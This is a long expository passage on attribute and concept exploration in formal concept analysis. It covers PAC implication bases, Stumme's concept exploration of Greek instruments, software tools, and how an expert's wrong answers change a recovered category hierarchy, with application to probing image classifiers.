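His algorithm still has a practical advantage. It visits premises by size rather than in lectic order, so questions with short premises come first, and several people can work on questions of the same size at once. The Kassel notes describe another way to make questions easier, which is to show the expert a shorter premise that doesn't change the meaning of the answer. Premises in the canonical basis are often longer than necessary because a pseudo-intent has to include everything that follows from its smaller parts. For example, one rule about the squares had the premise "parallel, common vertex and common segment", although a common segment already makes the squares parallel.

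### When the questions run into the thousands

Even a minimal basis can be too long to ask about. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2017), in *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases*, cite results showing that it can grow exponentially with the size of the table. For example, suppose a classifier has twenty labels for ten parts of a car, one for each part seen from the left and one for each seen from the right. It also has the label "complete", which it gives exactly when every part is visible from at least one side. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to choose one side for each part, and each resulting set of labels implies "complete". None of these rules follows from the others, so the expert has to confirm all 1,024, although the classifier has only 21 labels and a table of 30 well-chosen pictures is enough to produce the basis.

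The problem is that implications can't express "or", but the analyst can add columns that do. Adding a column for each of the ten parts, meaning "this part is visible from some side", shrinks the basis to 22 rules. Each part has two rules, one for being visible from the left and one for being visible from the right, and either implies that the part is visible from some side. The other two rules are that a car with all ten parts visible is complete and that a complete car has all ten parts visible. A long series of nearly identical questions is therefore a reason to stop and look for a missing column.

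A short basis can also require many counterexamples. If we replace "complete" with a label that the classifier gives whenever at least one part is visible from both sides, ten rules describe everything, one for each part. But no combination of other pictures can replace any of the 1,024 pictures that show every part from exactly one side, or any of the twenty that lack just one of the side labels, so the expert has to supply at least 1,044 counterexamples. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, identify this as a general weakness of exploration. They add that the waiting time between two questions can also grow exponentially, because the program goes through all the closed sets on the way to the next question.

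For a model, finding counterexamples is the easier problem, because the analyst can run the classifier on a large collection of pictures and enter the results before the first question. The expert is then asked only about implications that have no exception in the collection. If the table in the example starts with all six rows, two questions remain, and the answer to both is "yes". The expert only has to judge whether the regularities in the collection hold beyond it. The method depends on the crosses in the table being reliable, since one mislabeled picture can keep the expert from being asked about a true rule.

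### Rules known in advance

The program can also start with a list of implications it doesn't need to ask about. *A General Form of Attribute Exploration* covers such background knowledge in its main theorem. If the expert would confirm every implication on the list, exploration still ends with a complete set and adds as few new implications as possible. With b → w entered beforehand, the run above takes six questions. The program skips b by itself and goes to bw, where it asks whether bw → s holds, and the sparrow is a counterexample.

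The safest background rules hold because of how the analyst built the columns, like the rule that links the two cuts for "winged". If a neuron has one column for "active" and one for "inactive", no picture can have both. The analyst can enter this as a rule from the two columns to all attributes. The Kassel notes write such a rule with ⊥ on the right.

Entering an existing taxonomy as well would save many questions, and this is reasonable when the answers are about the subject. But the program never tests a background rule, so for the classifier that goes by body shape, whale → mammal would enter the hierarchy unchecked. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it assumes the list is correct.

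*Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (Yang and Lee, 2026) uses accepted rules as provisional background knowledge. Yang and Lee explore the symptoms of rare diseases with a small language model as the expert, so its answers are about the diseases. Their table starts without objects, as in the run above, but the list of attributes grows after each round, and rules accepted in earlier rounds make some later questions unnecessary. When a new counterexample conflicts with an old rule, the program rechecks the relevant cell of the table and records the conflict, but it doesn't withdraw the rule and everything that depended on it, so Yang and Lee do not claim a complete basis for their full list of 160 attributes.

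### Stopping early with a known margin of error

An approximate basis may be enough when the exact one cannot be obtained. The 2018 paper by Borchmann and colleagues gives a version of exploration that is "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. The analyst chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all label sets are closed under either the resulting rules or the exact rules, but not both. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of labels, the size of the exact basis, 1/ε and 1/δ.

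The program keeps a provisional list of rules and tests it on random label sets. For each set X, it checks whether X satisfies the rules on the list. To find out whether X is actually closed, it then asks whether X → a holds for each label a outside X. X is closed if every answer is "no".

Suppose the list of rules is empty and the program draws the set ws in the classifier example. The set breaks no rule, but it is not closed because ws → b holds, so the list is missing a rule. The program first adds a rule that is deliberately too strong, from ws to all labels. When it later draws bws, which is closed but breaks that rule, it reduces the conclusion to b. It shrinks premises in a similar way. If the list contains a rule with the premise bf and the program draws bs, it checks their overlap, b, finds that b is not closed either, and replaces the premise bf with b.

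A round ends when the program finds a disagreement and corrects the list. If a round passes without one, the program stops. The number of random sets it has to try in round i is

(1/ε) · (i + ln(1/δ)), rounded up.

If the list is still wrong about more than a share ε of all sets, each draw misses the error with probability below 1 − ε, and l draws all miss it with probability below (1 − ε)^l. The formula makes l large enough to keep this below δ/2^i in round i, so the failure probabilities of all the rounds, δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, add up to less than δ.

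For an error of 1 percent and a failure probability of 10 percent, the first round needs up to 331 random sets and the twentieth up to 2,231. (The formula in the 2017 paper uses a base-2 logarithm and gives 433 for the first round.) With thirty labels, testing one set takes up to 16 questions on average. If the program stops in the twentieth round, that round alone could take more than 35,000 questions, which is feasible for a program that runs the classifier but not for a person.

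The guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because it weights all label sets equally, including the vast majority that no picture ever has. For a hierarchy with a thousand categories over thirty labels, the absurd rule that nothing exists is wrong about only those thousand sets out of 2³⁰, an error of less than one in a million. Borchmann and colleagues recognize this problem and offer a stricter version, which requires the two lists of rules to extend all but a share ε of the label sets in the same way. It needs no more random sets than the first version. In the 2017 paper they also prove that the basic guarantee holds for any other way of drawing the sets. An analyst could therefore draw combinations that the classifier is likely to produce, and the margin of error would apply to those.

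### What the experiments found

Borchmann and colleagues tested the basic version at three error levels in 2018, using a simulated expert, a program that looked up every answer in a dataset. One dataset describes 101 animals by attributes such as "feathers" and "backbone", and its exact basis has 141 rules.

| Error ε | Rules found | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24 | 59,852 |
| 0.001 | 38 | 1,016,796 |
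| 0.0001 | 95 | 53,455,186 |

Ordinary exploration would have needed at most 242 questions for the exact result, one for each rule and at most one for each animal, since no animal can be a counterexample twice. The approximate version protects against exponential growth in bad cases, but on a dataset of this size it adds far more questions than it saves. Borchmann and colleagues suggest storing the expert's answers so the program can settle later questions itself, which should spare the expert many of them.

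They also list the 24 rules from one run with ε = 0.01. Six of them are false in the dataset, including one that implies all feathered animals are cat-sized. Yet the measured precision, the share of random attribute sets from which the rules infer only correct things, was 1.00. This is probably because hardly any animal has all the attributes in a random set, and when no animal does, every conclusion counts as correct. In a category hierarchy, a single false rule like this would put all birds in a category where many don't belong. False rules survive because the method starts with rules that conclude too much and trims them only when a random test exposes the error. Borchmann and colleagues describe a variant that checks every new rule with the expert before adding it, which seems the better choice for recovering a hierarchy.

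Recall, the share of random sets from which the rules infer everything they should, varied widely. In three single runs with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it was 0.09, 0.24 and 0.00. These results are hard to reconcile with the average of 80 percent that the same paper gives for repeated runs with ε = 0.1. On a second dataset, on breast cancer, between 38 and 50 rules were enough for a recall of at least 0.99 with ε = 0.01, although the exact basis has 10,739 rules. Many columns in that dataset are different values of the same measurement, so most random sets are contradictory and a few rules probably account for them. A set of rules can therefore have high recall and still miss nearly every rule that an analyst would care about.

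The earlier experiments, from 2017, gave better results, but on tables so small that the program could come close to checking every set of attributes. Borchmann and colleagues counted rules, which is a stricter test. On 3,939 random tables with ten attributes and ε = 0.01, the share of rules that were valid and the share of the exact basis that followed from them both averaged 0.999. Ten attributes allow only 1,024 sets. Every table had at least ten rules, so the program needs more than ten rounds to find them all, and its last round then draws over a thousand sets.

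The same paper includes an example small enough to inspect, a table of 13 airlines and the nine regions they flew to. With ε and δ both at 0.1, one run reproduced the exact basis except for one rule, because the random tests had missed Lufthansa, the only counterexample to that rule. With ε = 0.5, another run produced the rule that no airline flies to the Caribbean, although Air Canada and United Airlines both did. The measured error of that result was only about 0.11. Anyone using the approximate version on a classifier should therefore test each rule directly on pictures that meet its premise, whatever the overall error.

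### Software

Several programs can run an exploration. One of the oldest is Peter Burmeister's ConImp, which the Kassel notes recommend for its help with individual questions. It can offer shorter premises and conclusions, and it can show which combinations of attributes are still possible for a counterexample. Concept Explorer, or ConExp, has a graphical interface with a button for attribute exploration. It was last released in 2006. In *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024*, Vargas-García and Wachtel (2024) found that it starts with a current open-source version of Java but doesn't draw lattices. They got the drawings to work on recent Linux systems by installing an old Java version from Oracle's archive, and give the steps.

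Kriegel's Concept Explorer FX, a separate program, includes a prototype of his parallel method. Borchmann and colleagues ran their 2017 experiments in conexp-clj, a general-purpose program for formal concept analysis. The Exploration Game, which Ganter and colleagues used in their tutorial, runs in a web browser and takes its objects and attributes from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. With each question, it shows how many entries support the implication and how many refute it. An expert answering about a classifier would need a similar display that counts labelled pictures instead of Wikidata entries.

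## Asking directly which categories contain which

Attribute exploration finds only categories defined by combinations of attributes that the analyst chose beforehand. But an expert may know a few categories well without being able to list the attributes that define them. Concept exploration starts from a few of these categories, called basic concepts, and asks the expert which basic concepts contain, or are contained in, combinations of basic concepts. Wille sketched the idea in 1982. An earlier version of the procedure had become too complicated to program efficiently, so Stumme (1997), in *Concept Exploration*, built one from existing algorithms.

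### Two ways to combine categories

The greatest common subcategory of two categories (A₁, B₁) and (A₂, B₂), written ∧, is the broadest category contained in both. Its objects are A₁ ∩ A₂ and its labels are (B₁ ∪ B₂)″. Their least common supercategory, written ∨, is the narrowest category that contains both. Its objects are (A₁ ∪ A₂)″ and its labels are B₁ ∩ B₂.

In the classifier example, the category bws contains the penguin and the duck, and fs contains the duck and the flying fish. Their greatest common subcategory contains only the duck. They share only the label s, so their least common supercategory is everything that swims. That includes the trout, which is in neither category. Adding a column "seen out of the water", with a cross for everything except the trout, would exclude the trout.

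Supercategories are therefore harder to determine than overlaps. *Exploration Tools in Formal Concept Analysis* (Stumme, 1995) explains that an overlap depends on which objects are under discussion, while a supercategory depends on which attributes the expert allows. The name of the field usually makes the objects clear, but outside mathematics the allowed attributes are often vague. *Knowledge Acquisition by Distributive Concept Exploration*, also by Stumme, gives cats and dogs as an example. The category directly above them could be carnivores, four-legged carnivores or something narrower still, down to a category containing only cats and dogs.

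### Greek instruments in five rounds

Concept exploration alternates between the two operations until a round adds nothing. The first round forms all greatest common subcategories of the basic categories, and the second forms all least common supercategories of the results. The odd rounds use a modified attribute exploration with categories as columns. The even rounds use the same algorithm with rows and columns swapped, an idea that Stumme credits to Burmeister, who wrote ConImp.

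His example is a knowledge engineer who needs a hierarchy of types for describing ancient Greek musical instruments. The engineer starts with the types chord instrument (one with strings), kythara (a harp associated with Apollo), wind instrument, and aulos (an oboe-like instrument associated with Dionysus). The first round takes eight questions.

| Category | Which of the other types contain it? | New category |
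|---|---|---|
| everything | none | instrument |
| chord instrument | none | |
| kythara | chord instrument | |
| wind instrument | none | |
| chord instrument ∧ wind instrument | none | aeols-harp |
| chord instrument ∧ kythara ∧ wind instrument | aulos | nothing |
| aulos | wind instrument | |
| chord instrument ∧ wind instrument ∧ aulos | kythara | |

When a combination does not match an existing category, the program asks the expert to name it. The aeols-harp, for example, is a harp whose strings vibrate in the wind, so it is both a chord and a wind instrument. The sixth answer holds because no kythara is a wind instrument, and an empty category lies inside every other category. The four types allow sixteen combinations, and the answers determine the other eight without further questions.

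After this round, chord instrument is the only category directly above both kythara and aeols-harp in the diagram, but only the second round tests whether it is their least common supercategory. When asked whether all chord instruments belong to kythara ∨ aeols-harp, the expert says no and names this narrower category "harp". The expert also names kythara ∨ aulos "ancient Greek instrument", but decides that kythara, aulos and aeols-harp have no common supercategory narrower than "instrument".

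| Round | Operation | New categories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∧ | instrument, aeols-harp, nothing | 7 |
| 2 | ∨ | ancient Greek instrument, harp, wind instrument with vibrating part | 10 |
| 3 | ∧ | ancient Greek chord instrument, ancient Greek harp, ancient Greek wind instrument, ancient Greek wind instrument with vibrating part | 14 |
| 4 | ∨ | chord instrument without bow | 15 |
| 5 | ∧ | none | 15 |

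The fifth round runs through without a single question, and the exploration stops.

"Chord instrument without bow" is the narrowest category that contains both the harps and the ancient Greek chord instruments. The result has no separate category for the corresponding combination of ancient Greek wind instruments and wind instruments with a vibrating part, so the expert must have equated it with "wind instrument". Nothing about the instruments required treating the chord and wind categories differently. Stumme writes that whether to treat two categories as the same depends essentially on the purpose of the exploration.

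### An expert who refuses every identification

Stumme also describes a very pedantic user who accepts that every kythara is a chord instrument and every aulos is a wind instrument, but denies every other containment. Every question then creates a new category, so the exploration never ends.

No single round can go on forever, because m categories have at most 2ᵐ combinations. The alternation causes the problem, and three unrelated basic categories x, y and z are enough for it. Starting with p = x, one can repeatedly replace p by

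x ∨ (y ∧ (z ∨ (x ∧ (y ∨ (z ∧ p))))).

Each replacement gives a strictly broader category than the last, unless the expert equates two categories that the laws of lattices leave distinct. This may matter little in practice. Stumme reports in *Distributive Concept Exploration* (1998) that infinite results do not occur in real use, and he explains in his 1995 paper that the basic categories are usually related closely enough to prevent them. The expert can also end the exploration in the next round by answering "all" to every remaining question. That gives a complete lattice, but the expert may have equated some categories only in order to stop.

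Because the dialogue may never end, Stumme made the procedure work breadth first, finishing all combinations of one depth before starting on deeper ones. If the expert stops after round k, the program has found every category that a formula of complexity up to k can describe and determined their order. A depth-first program could use the whole session on a few basic categories and never reach the others. Someone who stopped the instruments example after the second round would have ten correctly ordered categories, including "harp" and "ancient Greek instrument", but not their overlap, "ancient Greek harp".

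This guarantee requires the expert to confirm new categories one at a time. Stumme considered a method that would let the expert confirm or reject several at once. In first experiments, merging categories too early stopped new ones from appearing, while merging too late produced very many candidates that did not really differ.

### Starting from objects, or allowing "or"

Object exploration is attribute exploration with the roles of objects and attributes reversed. It is used when the objects are known but the list of attributes is incomplete. The program asks whether every attribute shared by one set of objects is also shared by another set. An expert who says no has to name an attribute that the first set shares and the second does not. Stumme describes a project at the technical university in Darmstadt that used this method to find keywords for 20 books on technology research. When asked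 whether everything true of one book was also true of another, the experts answered that only the first was about philosophy, which gave them a keyword. He notes that the method can take some effort even with a small number of objects. An analyst could use the same questions to look for missing columns, by showing an expert pictures with identical rows and asking what sets them apart.

Distributive concept exploration removes the vagueness of supercategories by allowing attributes that contain "or". The narrowest category above cats and dogs then contains exactly the cats and the dogs. Lattices built this way obey the distributive law,

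x ∧ (y ∨ z) = (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z),

and n basic categories can generate at most 2 to the power of 2ⁿ categories in such a lattice, so the exploration always ends. It may still take far too long, since four unrelated basic categories already generate 168. The program adds the basic categories one by one, and Stumme recommends beginning with closely related ones to keep the intermediate tables small.

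The law would change the instruments example. The category of ancient Greek chord instruments is written as chord instrument ∧ (kythara ∨ aulos). If ∨ means only "or", this category contains only kytharas, because no aulos has strings. Stumme's expert used "ancient Greek instrument" more broadly, so the category could also include a Greek lute. With plain unions and the same first-round answers, the four types generate at most 14 categories, which include none of the four that the expert named in the third round.

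In other cases the unions make the hierarchy larger. Stumme explored seven categories of pure chemical substances, such as "compound", "acid" and "salt". Attribute exploration gives a lattice of ten categories, while the distributive version gives 55, many of which he concedes may not be interesting. The larger lattice does answer some questions that the smaller one can't, such as whether there are compounds other than acids, bases and salts. (There are, for example carbon dioxide.)

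A fixed set of columns seldom justifies assuming the distributive law. In *Rises for Measuring Local Distributivity in Lattices*, Abdulla, Hille and colleagues (2025) split the law into two conditions, both of which a distributive lattice must meet. They observe that lattices from real data nearly meet one, join-distributivity, but fall much further short of the other. In the classifier example, allowing every union raises the number of categories from ten to fifteen, not counting an empty one. The analyst learns nothing new about the classifier from the five additional categories, which only combine existing ones with "or".

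### When to ask about categories instead of rules

If the columns are fixed, it is better to ask about implications, because the dialogue is certain to end and the expert can justify a "no" with a single picture as a counterexample. Stumme left counterexamples out of his 1997 procedure because the expert would have to go through the known objects again for every new supercategory. An object can belong to a supercategory without belonging to either of the categories that generated it.

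Direct questions are more useful when the columns are clearly incomplete. For example, a classifier that gives each picture only one label has a flat hierarchy, and an expert who compares pairs of labels can suggest categories between the labels and "everything". Stumme prefers the distributive version when there is no natural set of attributes, because its supercategories have a definite meaning and its dialogue is simpler. He recommends the general version when the attributes are settled and the starting categories are certain to be categories of the field.

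### Whether an unnamed category exists in the model

Stumme's engineer can invent categories because the goal is a useful vocabulary, and "harp" belongs in it as soon as someone needs the word. In an image classifier's hierarchy, adding "harp" is a factual claim that the classifier treats kytharas and aeols-harps alike in some respect that does not extend to all chord instruments. An expert who knows about harps will suggest the category whether or not that claim is true. "Ancient Greek instrument" is even more doubtful, since a photograph may not show where an instrument comes from.

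Distributive concept exploration already requires suitable evidence from an expert who denies that category s lies inside category t. The expert must give a separating pair, Stumme's term for an object in s and an attribute that everything in t has but this object lacks. To show that the classifier has a category of harps narrower than "chord instrument", the expert would need a picture of another chord instrument, such as a violin, and a signal in the model that is present for every kythara and aeols-harp but absent for the violin. An expert who can't produce such a pair should accept the identification. This rule would stop the pedantic user, and with a fixed collection of pictures it also guarantees that the questions end, because n pictures form at most 2ⁿ different sets.

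The result still depends on which signals count as attributes. If only the model's output labels count, a program can calculate every supercategory from the table without the expert. If any combination of neurons counts, including combinations with "or", every union of categories is also a category, so finding one is not evidence of the hierarchy the model uses.

One compromise is to allow only detectors that consist of a direction in activation space and a threshold, since joining two of them with "or" does not usually give another. If all such detectors count, though, almost any two categories would probably have a narrow supercategory of their own, even kytharas and trout. For example, a picture belongs to the least common supercategory of kytharas and aeols-harps only if its activations lie in the convex hull of theirs, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.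 Some direction and threshold will separate any picture outside the hull from those categories. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, few other pictures are likely to fall inside.

A detector that fits the pictures used to build it is therefore weak evidence. A stricter test would train a detector to tell kytharas from violins and guitars, then check whether it also responds to aeols-harps and concert harps, which were not in its training pictures. The analyst would repeat this with arbitrary pairs, such as kytharas and trumpets. If the detector generalizes to harps no better than to trumpets, there is no reason to think "harp" is the model's category rather than the expert's. No published concept exploration of a neural network seems to have included such a test.

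Even if the detector carries over, the name may be wrong. Kytharas and old harps are often in museums, so the detector may be responding to glass cases. The analyst can check this with pictures of harps on a concert stage and of violins behind glass. A category that passes these checks can become a new column, and the expert can then answer ordinary questions about implications involving it.

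## How a wrong answer changes the hierarchy, and how to find it

Exploration settles every implication correctly only if the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose the expert forgets flying fish during the seven-question run on the picture classifier. The third question is whether everything that flies is winged. The only flying thing in the table at that point is the bat, and the expert says yes. The program then asks the same four remaining questions as before and stops, and the result looks complete. But f → w is false of the classifier, and the hierarchy has eight categories instead of ten because f and fs are missing. Together with ws → b, f → w also implies that whatever flies and swims is a bird, a rule the expert never saw. In total, 14 of the 145 implications that are false of the classifier now count as true.

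A wrong "no" adds categories instead. Suppose the expert accepts no false rule but rejects ws → b, thinking they remember a picture of a water bug that the classifier labelled "winged" and "swims" but not "bird". No such picture exists, but the invented row makes the program reject a true rule. The program then has to ask about the narrower rule wfs → b, which the expert correctly accepts. The run takes eight questions and gives eleven categories, of which ws is the new one.

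The table shows what happens if the expert gets one of the seven questions wrong and answers all others correctly.

| Question | Mistake | Questions asked | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no mistake) | | 7 | 10 |
| ∅ → bwfs | accepts it | 1 | 1 |
| ∅ → s | accepts it | 6 | 4 |
| f → w | accepts it | 7 | 8 |
| w → f | accepts it | conflict by the seventh | |
| ws → b | invents a row ws | 8 | 11 |
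| b → ws | accepts it | 6 | 8 |
| b → w | invents a row b | 9 | 11 |

False rules with short premises tend to do the most damage because they apply to more label sets. The program asks about short premises early, so the expert's concentration matters most at the beginning.

Only one of the seven mistakes shows up during the run. An expert who forgets penguins may accept w → f, that everything winged flies. Later the program asks whether all birds are winged and fly. This time the expert thinks of the penguin, whose row breaks w → f, and a program that compares each new row with the accepted rules can report the conflict. No such conflict appears after the expert accepts f → w. The program skips every label set that breaks the rule, and all its later questions are about winged things or birds. Every true counterexample to those questions is winged, so it respects f → w. The flying fish is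 neither winged nor a bird, so it can't be a counterexample to any of them.

Adding more pictures can correct a wrong "yes", since one flying fish is enough to refute f → w, but it can't correct a wrong "no", because the invented row stays in the table. Kuznetsov and Revenko (2014), in *Interactive Error Correction in Implicative Theories*, point out that this holds for data tables in general, where no amount of correct data added later undoes the effect of an erroneous row on the rules derived from the table. For a model, the analyst can prevent invented rows by running the classifier on an actual picture, but finding a wrong "yes" takes other means, including later tests on the model.

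### How errors add up

Suppose each answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that all seven answers are right is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. For fifty answers it is about 0.08, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 92 percent.

The analyst could ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This fails only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has a probability of

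3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007.

The chance of getting all fifty questions right then rises to about 0.70. A third answer is needed only when the first two differ, so the fifty questions take about 105 answers rather than 150. With five answers per question, the chance is about 0.94.

These figures assume that the repeated answers are independent, which is unrealistic for one person. An expert who forgets flying fish on Monday will probably forget them again on Tuesday, or may remember Monday's answer and repeat it. Suppose the expert has a fixed false belief about 4 percent of the questions and slips at random on 1 percent of the rest. The overall error rate is still about 5 percent, but taking the majority of three answers removes only the random slips, and the chance of fifty correct results is 0.13 instead of 0.70. Asking several experts may work better, provided they don't share false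 beliefs.

### How often people get such questions wrong

Published error rates for attribute exploration are hard to find. The closest measurements come from work on ontologies, formal descriptions of a field made up of rules such as "every mathematics student is a student". If an ontology contains a faulty rule, a debugging program can look for it by asking a person which statements should follow from the ontology. Rodler, Jannach and colleagues planted faults in two ontologies and had master's students search for them (*Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*, 2019).

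In the main study, 23 students used such a program and answered 11.6 questions on average. Six of them reached a wrong diagnosis, which can't happen if every answer is correct. If their errors were independent, the error rate would be about 2.6 percent per question, and the chance of answering fifty questions without a mistake would be about 0.27. The students had a written description of the field to consult while they answered, so these were mostly errors of reading and logic. An expert who answers from memory, or who has to infer what a neural network does, could easily make more.

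The students' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were 93 percent confident on average, but only 17 of the 23 succeeded. In an earlier study without automatic questions, 29 students were 83 percent confident on average, but only ten found all the faults, and those who failed were slightly more confident than those who succeeded. An analyst therefore can't rely on experts to point out which of their answers need checking.

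In the earlier study, the students wrote their own statements about what should or should not follow, and got 10 percent of the positive statements and 24 percent of the negative ones wrong. A negative statement resembles a "no" in an exploration, so "no" may be the riskier answer, but it is also the one an analyst can check with a picture.

The wording of a question also matters. In a separate exercise, the students always understood statements of the form "X is a subclass of Y" but had trouble with nested conditions and negation. A question such as b → w has the easy subclass form. Columns like "neuron 12 inactive" introduce negation, and a premise that combines several of them is likely to be even harder.

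Researchers in education have put similar questions to teachers. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990), in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, describe a student's knowledge by the set of problems the student can solve, and call each possible set a state. They assume that combining two states gives another state. The sets of problems that students fail are then closed under intersection, so implications can describe them exactly, as they describe categories. In one of their examples, a student who fails both problem 1 and problem 3 also fails problem 2. They built their first list of states from an experienced teacher's answers, then shortened it substantially using data from several hundred students. One would expect too many states if the teacher had rejected some true rules, as in the run with the water bug.

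In *Knowledge assessment*, Kambouri, Koppen and colleagues (1994) discuss QUERY, a routine for questioning experts in this field. *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure* later reported that several experiments had shown the limits of relying on an expert alone under realistic conditions.

### Tracing a false consequence back to an answer

An expert who accepts a false rule may still notice that its consequences are wrong. After a run, the program can list short rules that follow from the accepted ones but that the expert has never seen. In the run without the flying fish, one of these is fs → b, which means that whatever flies and swims is a bird. The phrase "flies and swims" may well remind the expert of flying fish.

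The program can then show how it derived the rule. It started with fs, added w because of f → w, and added b because of ws → b, so at least one of these two rules must be wrong. To find out which, the analyst asks whether everything that flies and swims is also winged. The answer is no, because the flying fish is not winged, so f → w is false. If the answer were yes, the picture that refutes fs → b would show something that is winged and swims but is not a bird, so ws → b would be false.

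With longer derivations, the analyst can start by asking about the middle of the chain. Rodler and colleagues give an example in which A is inside B, B inside C, C inside D and D inside R. Some object belongs to A but should not belong to R, so one of the four rules must be wrong. The analyst first asks whether the object belongs to C. If it does, the fault is in one of the last two rules. Otherwise it is in one of the first two. A second question identifies the faulty rule, and a chain twice as long needs only a third.

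In the main study, each student used automatic questions for one ontology and self-written test statements for the other. The automatic questions reduced the average time from 34.0 to 24.9 minutes and the number of mouse clicks from 139 to 64. Students found about the same share of faults either way, 91.3 percent with the questions and 89.1 percent without. In the earlier study, showing people the possible faults did not help much. Five of the 14 students who always had the correct set of faults among the top three on the screen identified it, as did five of the 15 who had it further down the list.

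When the answers describe a model, an implausible consequence may still be true. For example, whale → fish is true of the classifier that goes by body shape. The analyst should therefore look for a picture that breaks the suspicious rule before changing anything.

Once the analyst knows which answer is wrong, they can repair the result without starting over. The other answers are separate statements about the classifier, so they remain as reliable as before. For the forgotten flying fish, the analyst deletes f → w, adds the row fs, and restarts the program with the other rules as background knowledge and all counterexamples in the table. The program asks no further questions and recovers the ten categories. For the invented water bug, the analyst deletes the row ws and restarts the program. It asks only about ws → b, and once the expert accepts that rule, wfs → b is redundant.

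Kuznetsov and Revenko mention similar earlier work on description logics, the formal languages used to write ontologies. That work also keeps what the expert has already contributed, but it relies on a separate tracing method to find the mistake.

### Checking a new row against the old ones

An expert can also choose a good counterexample but describe it wrongly. Suppose the expert rejects b → ws by naming the sparrow but forgets its cross under "winged", so the row is bf instead of bwf. The table already contains the trout, the bat, the flying fish and the penguin. Kuznetsov and Revenko propose a check for this situation, which works as follows:

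1. Compare the new row with every old row and keep the largest overlaps. Here these are f, which the new row shares with the bat and the flying fish, and b, which it shares with the penguin.
2. For each overlap, find the old objects that have all its labels and ask whether the new object should resemble them more closely. If they all have a label that the new row lacks, ask whether the overlap implies it. If the new row has a label that none of them has, ask whether the overlap rules it out.
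3. If the expert accepts any of these rules, correct the row.

For the overlap f, the program asks whether nothing that flies is a bird. For b, it asks whether every bird is winged, every bird swims, and no bird flies, as three separate questions. The expert accepts only that every bird is winged, which reveals the missing cross.

The questions about ruling out a label are meant to find crosses that shouldn't be in the row. In a quadrilateral example, a row contains both "all sides equal" and "at least three different sides". No old object has all the attributes in this row, so every other attribute formally follows from them. A check only for missing crosses would suggest adding a cross for every other attribute, when the right correction is to remove one.

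The running time grows with the square of the number of rows times the number of columns. Comparing the row with the canonical basis would also find missing crosses, but it can take far longer because the program must first compute the basis.

Kuznetsov and Revenko tested the method on three public datasets. They repeatedly picked a row, introduced one to three errors at random, and counted the errors as found only if questions with a single premise covered all of them.

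| Dataset | Rows × columns | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECT (heart scans) | 267 × 23 | 0.548 | 0.242 | 0.131 |
| house-votes-84 (votes in Congress) | 232 × 17 | 0.712 | 0.217 | 0.071 |
| kr-vs-kp (chess endgames) | 3,198 × 36 | 0.786 | 0.393 | 0.247 |

An expert who corrects one error and then repeats the check could do better than the results in the last two columns. The average number of questions per row ranged from 2.4 for the heart scans to more than 18 for the other two datasets with three errors, which is a lot of questions to answer for one counterexample.

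The method also assumes that the expert's answers are always correct. For the invented water bug, with the row ws, the only question it would produce is whether ws → b holds, which the expert has just answered wrongly. So it can catch mistakes in describing an object but not false beliefs. If the columns are the classifier's own labels, the classifier can fill in the row, so the check is hardly needed. It is more useful when people supply some of the crosses.

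Exploration itself can help find errors in an existing database. *Improving attribute exploration for the detection and correction of anomalies* (Saab, Huchard and Martin, 2022) applies it to Knomana, a database of more than 45,000 descriptions of how people use plants. If a rule holds in the data but the expert knows it is false, this suggests that some descriptions are missing or wrong. With 35 attributes there are thousands of rules, so Saab and colleagues let experts sort the attribute columns by relevance before the questions start. The order used for the classifier starts with combinations of the rightmost columns, so the most important attributes belong on the right.

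### Accepting rules that hold most of the time

One bad picture in a large starting collection can stop the program from asking about a true rule. For example, if 990 of 1,000 pictures labelled "bird" are also labelled "winged", the program never asks about b → w during ordinary exploration.

Borchmann (2013) proposes asking about such rules anyway in *Exploration by Confidence*. The confidence of a rule is the share of objects meeting its premise that also meet its conclusion, here 990 out of 1,000, or 0.99. (If no object meets the premise, the confidence is 1.) The analyst chooses a threshold, such as 0.95, and the program asks about rules that reach it, even if some pictures break them. The program uses the pictures in the collection only to calculate confidence. It records the expert's counterexamples in a separate table, and a single counterexample there is enough to reject a rule.

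Confidence is harder to handle than strict validity because it can fall when rules are combined. If A ⊆ B ⊆ C, the confidence of A → C is the product of the confidences of A → B and B → C. Two rules with a confidence of 0.95 therefore give one with about 0.90, which is below the threshold even though both original rules pass. Borchmann gives one algorithm that keeps the number of accepted rules as small as possible but may take a long time to find the next question, and another that finds questions faster but asks more of them. He presents the approach as a heuristic and leaves implementing and testing it to future work.

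With a threshold of 0.95, a rule can have an exception only if at least 20 pictures meet its premise, so one bad picture can still hide a true rule about a rare category. The method also assumes that the expert answers consistently and correctly, so it does not correct for the expert's mistakes.

A classifier may actually break the rule on the ten birds without the label "winged", as with the sleeping bird. If the expert accepts b → w anyway, the rule should be recorded with its confidence, so that nobody later mistakes it for an exact rule.

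The analyst can also list the exceptions individually. Stumme (1995) does this in *Attribute Exploration with Background Implications and Exceptions* for graphs, which are sets of points with lines between them. He explored ten properties of graphs, first without exceptions and then with them. With exceptions, the expert could not use a graph to reject a rule if no other graph had exactly the same properties. Five such graphs became exceptions, and he notes them next to the rules they break.

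For the classifier, the analyst could accept b → w and list the photograph of the sleeping bird as an exception. Unlike a confidence value, a list lets the analyst see what the exceptions have in common. If they are all sleeping birds, the table may need a column "wings visible". Lists also stay manageable when rules are combined, because any picture that breaks a derived rule also breaks at least one of the rules it was derived from, so it is already on that rule's list.

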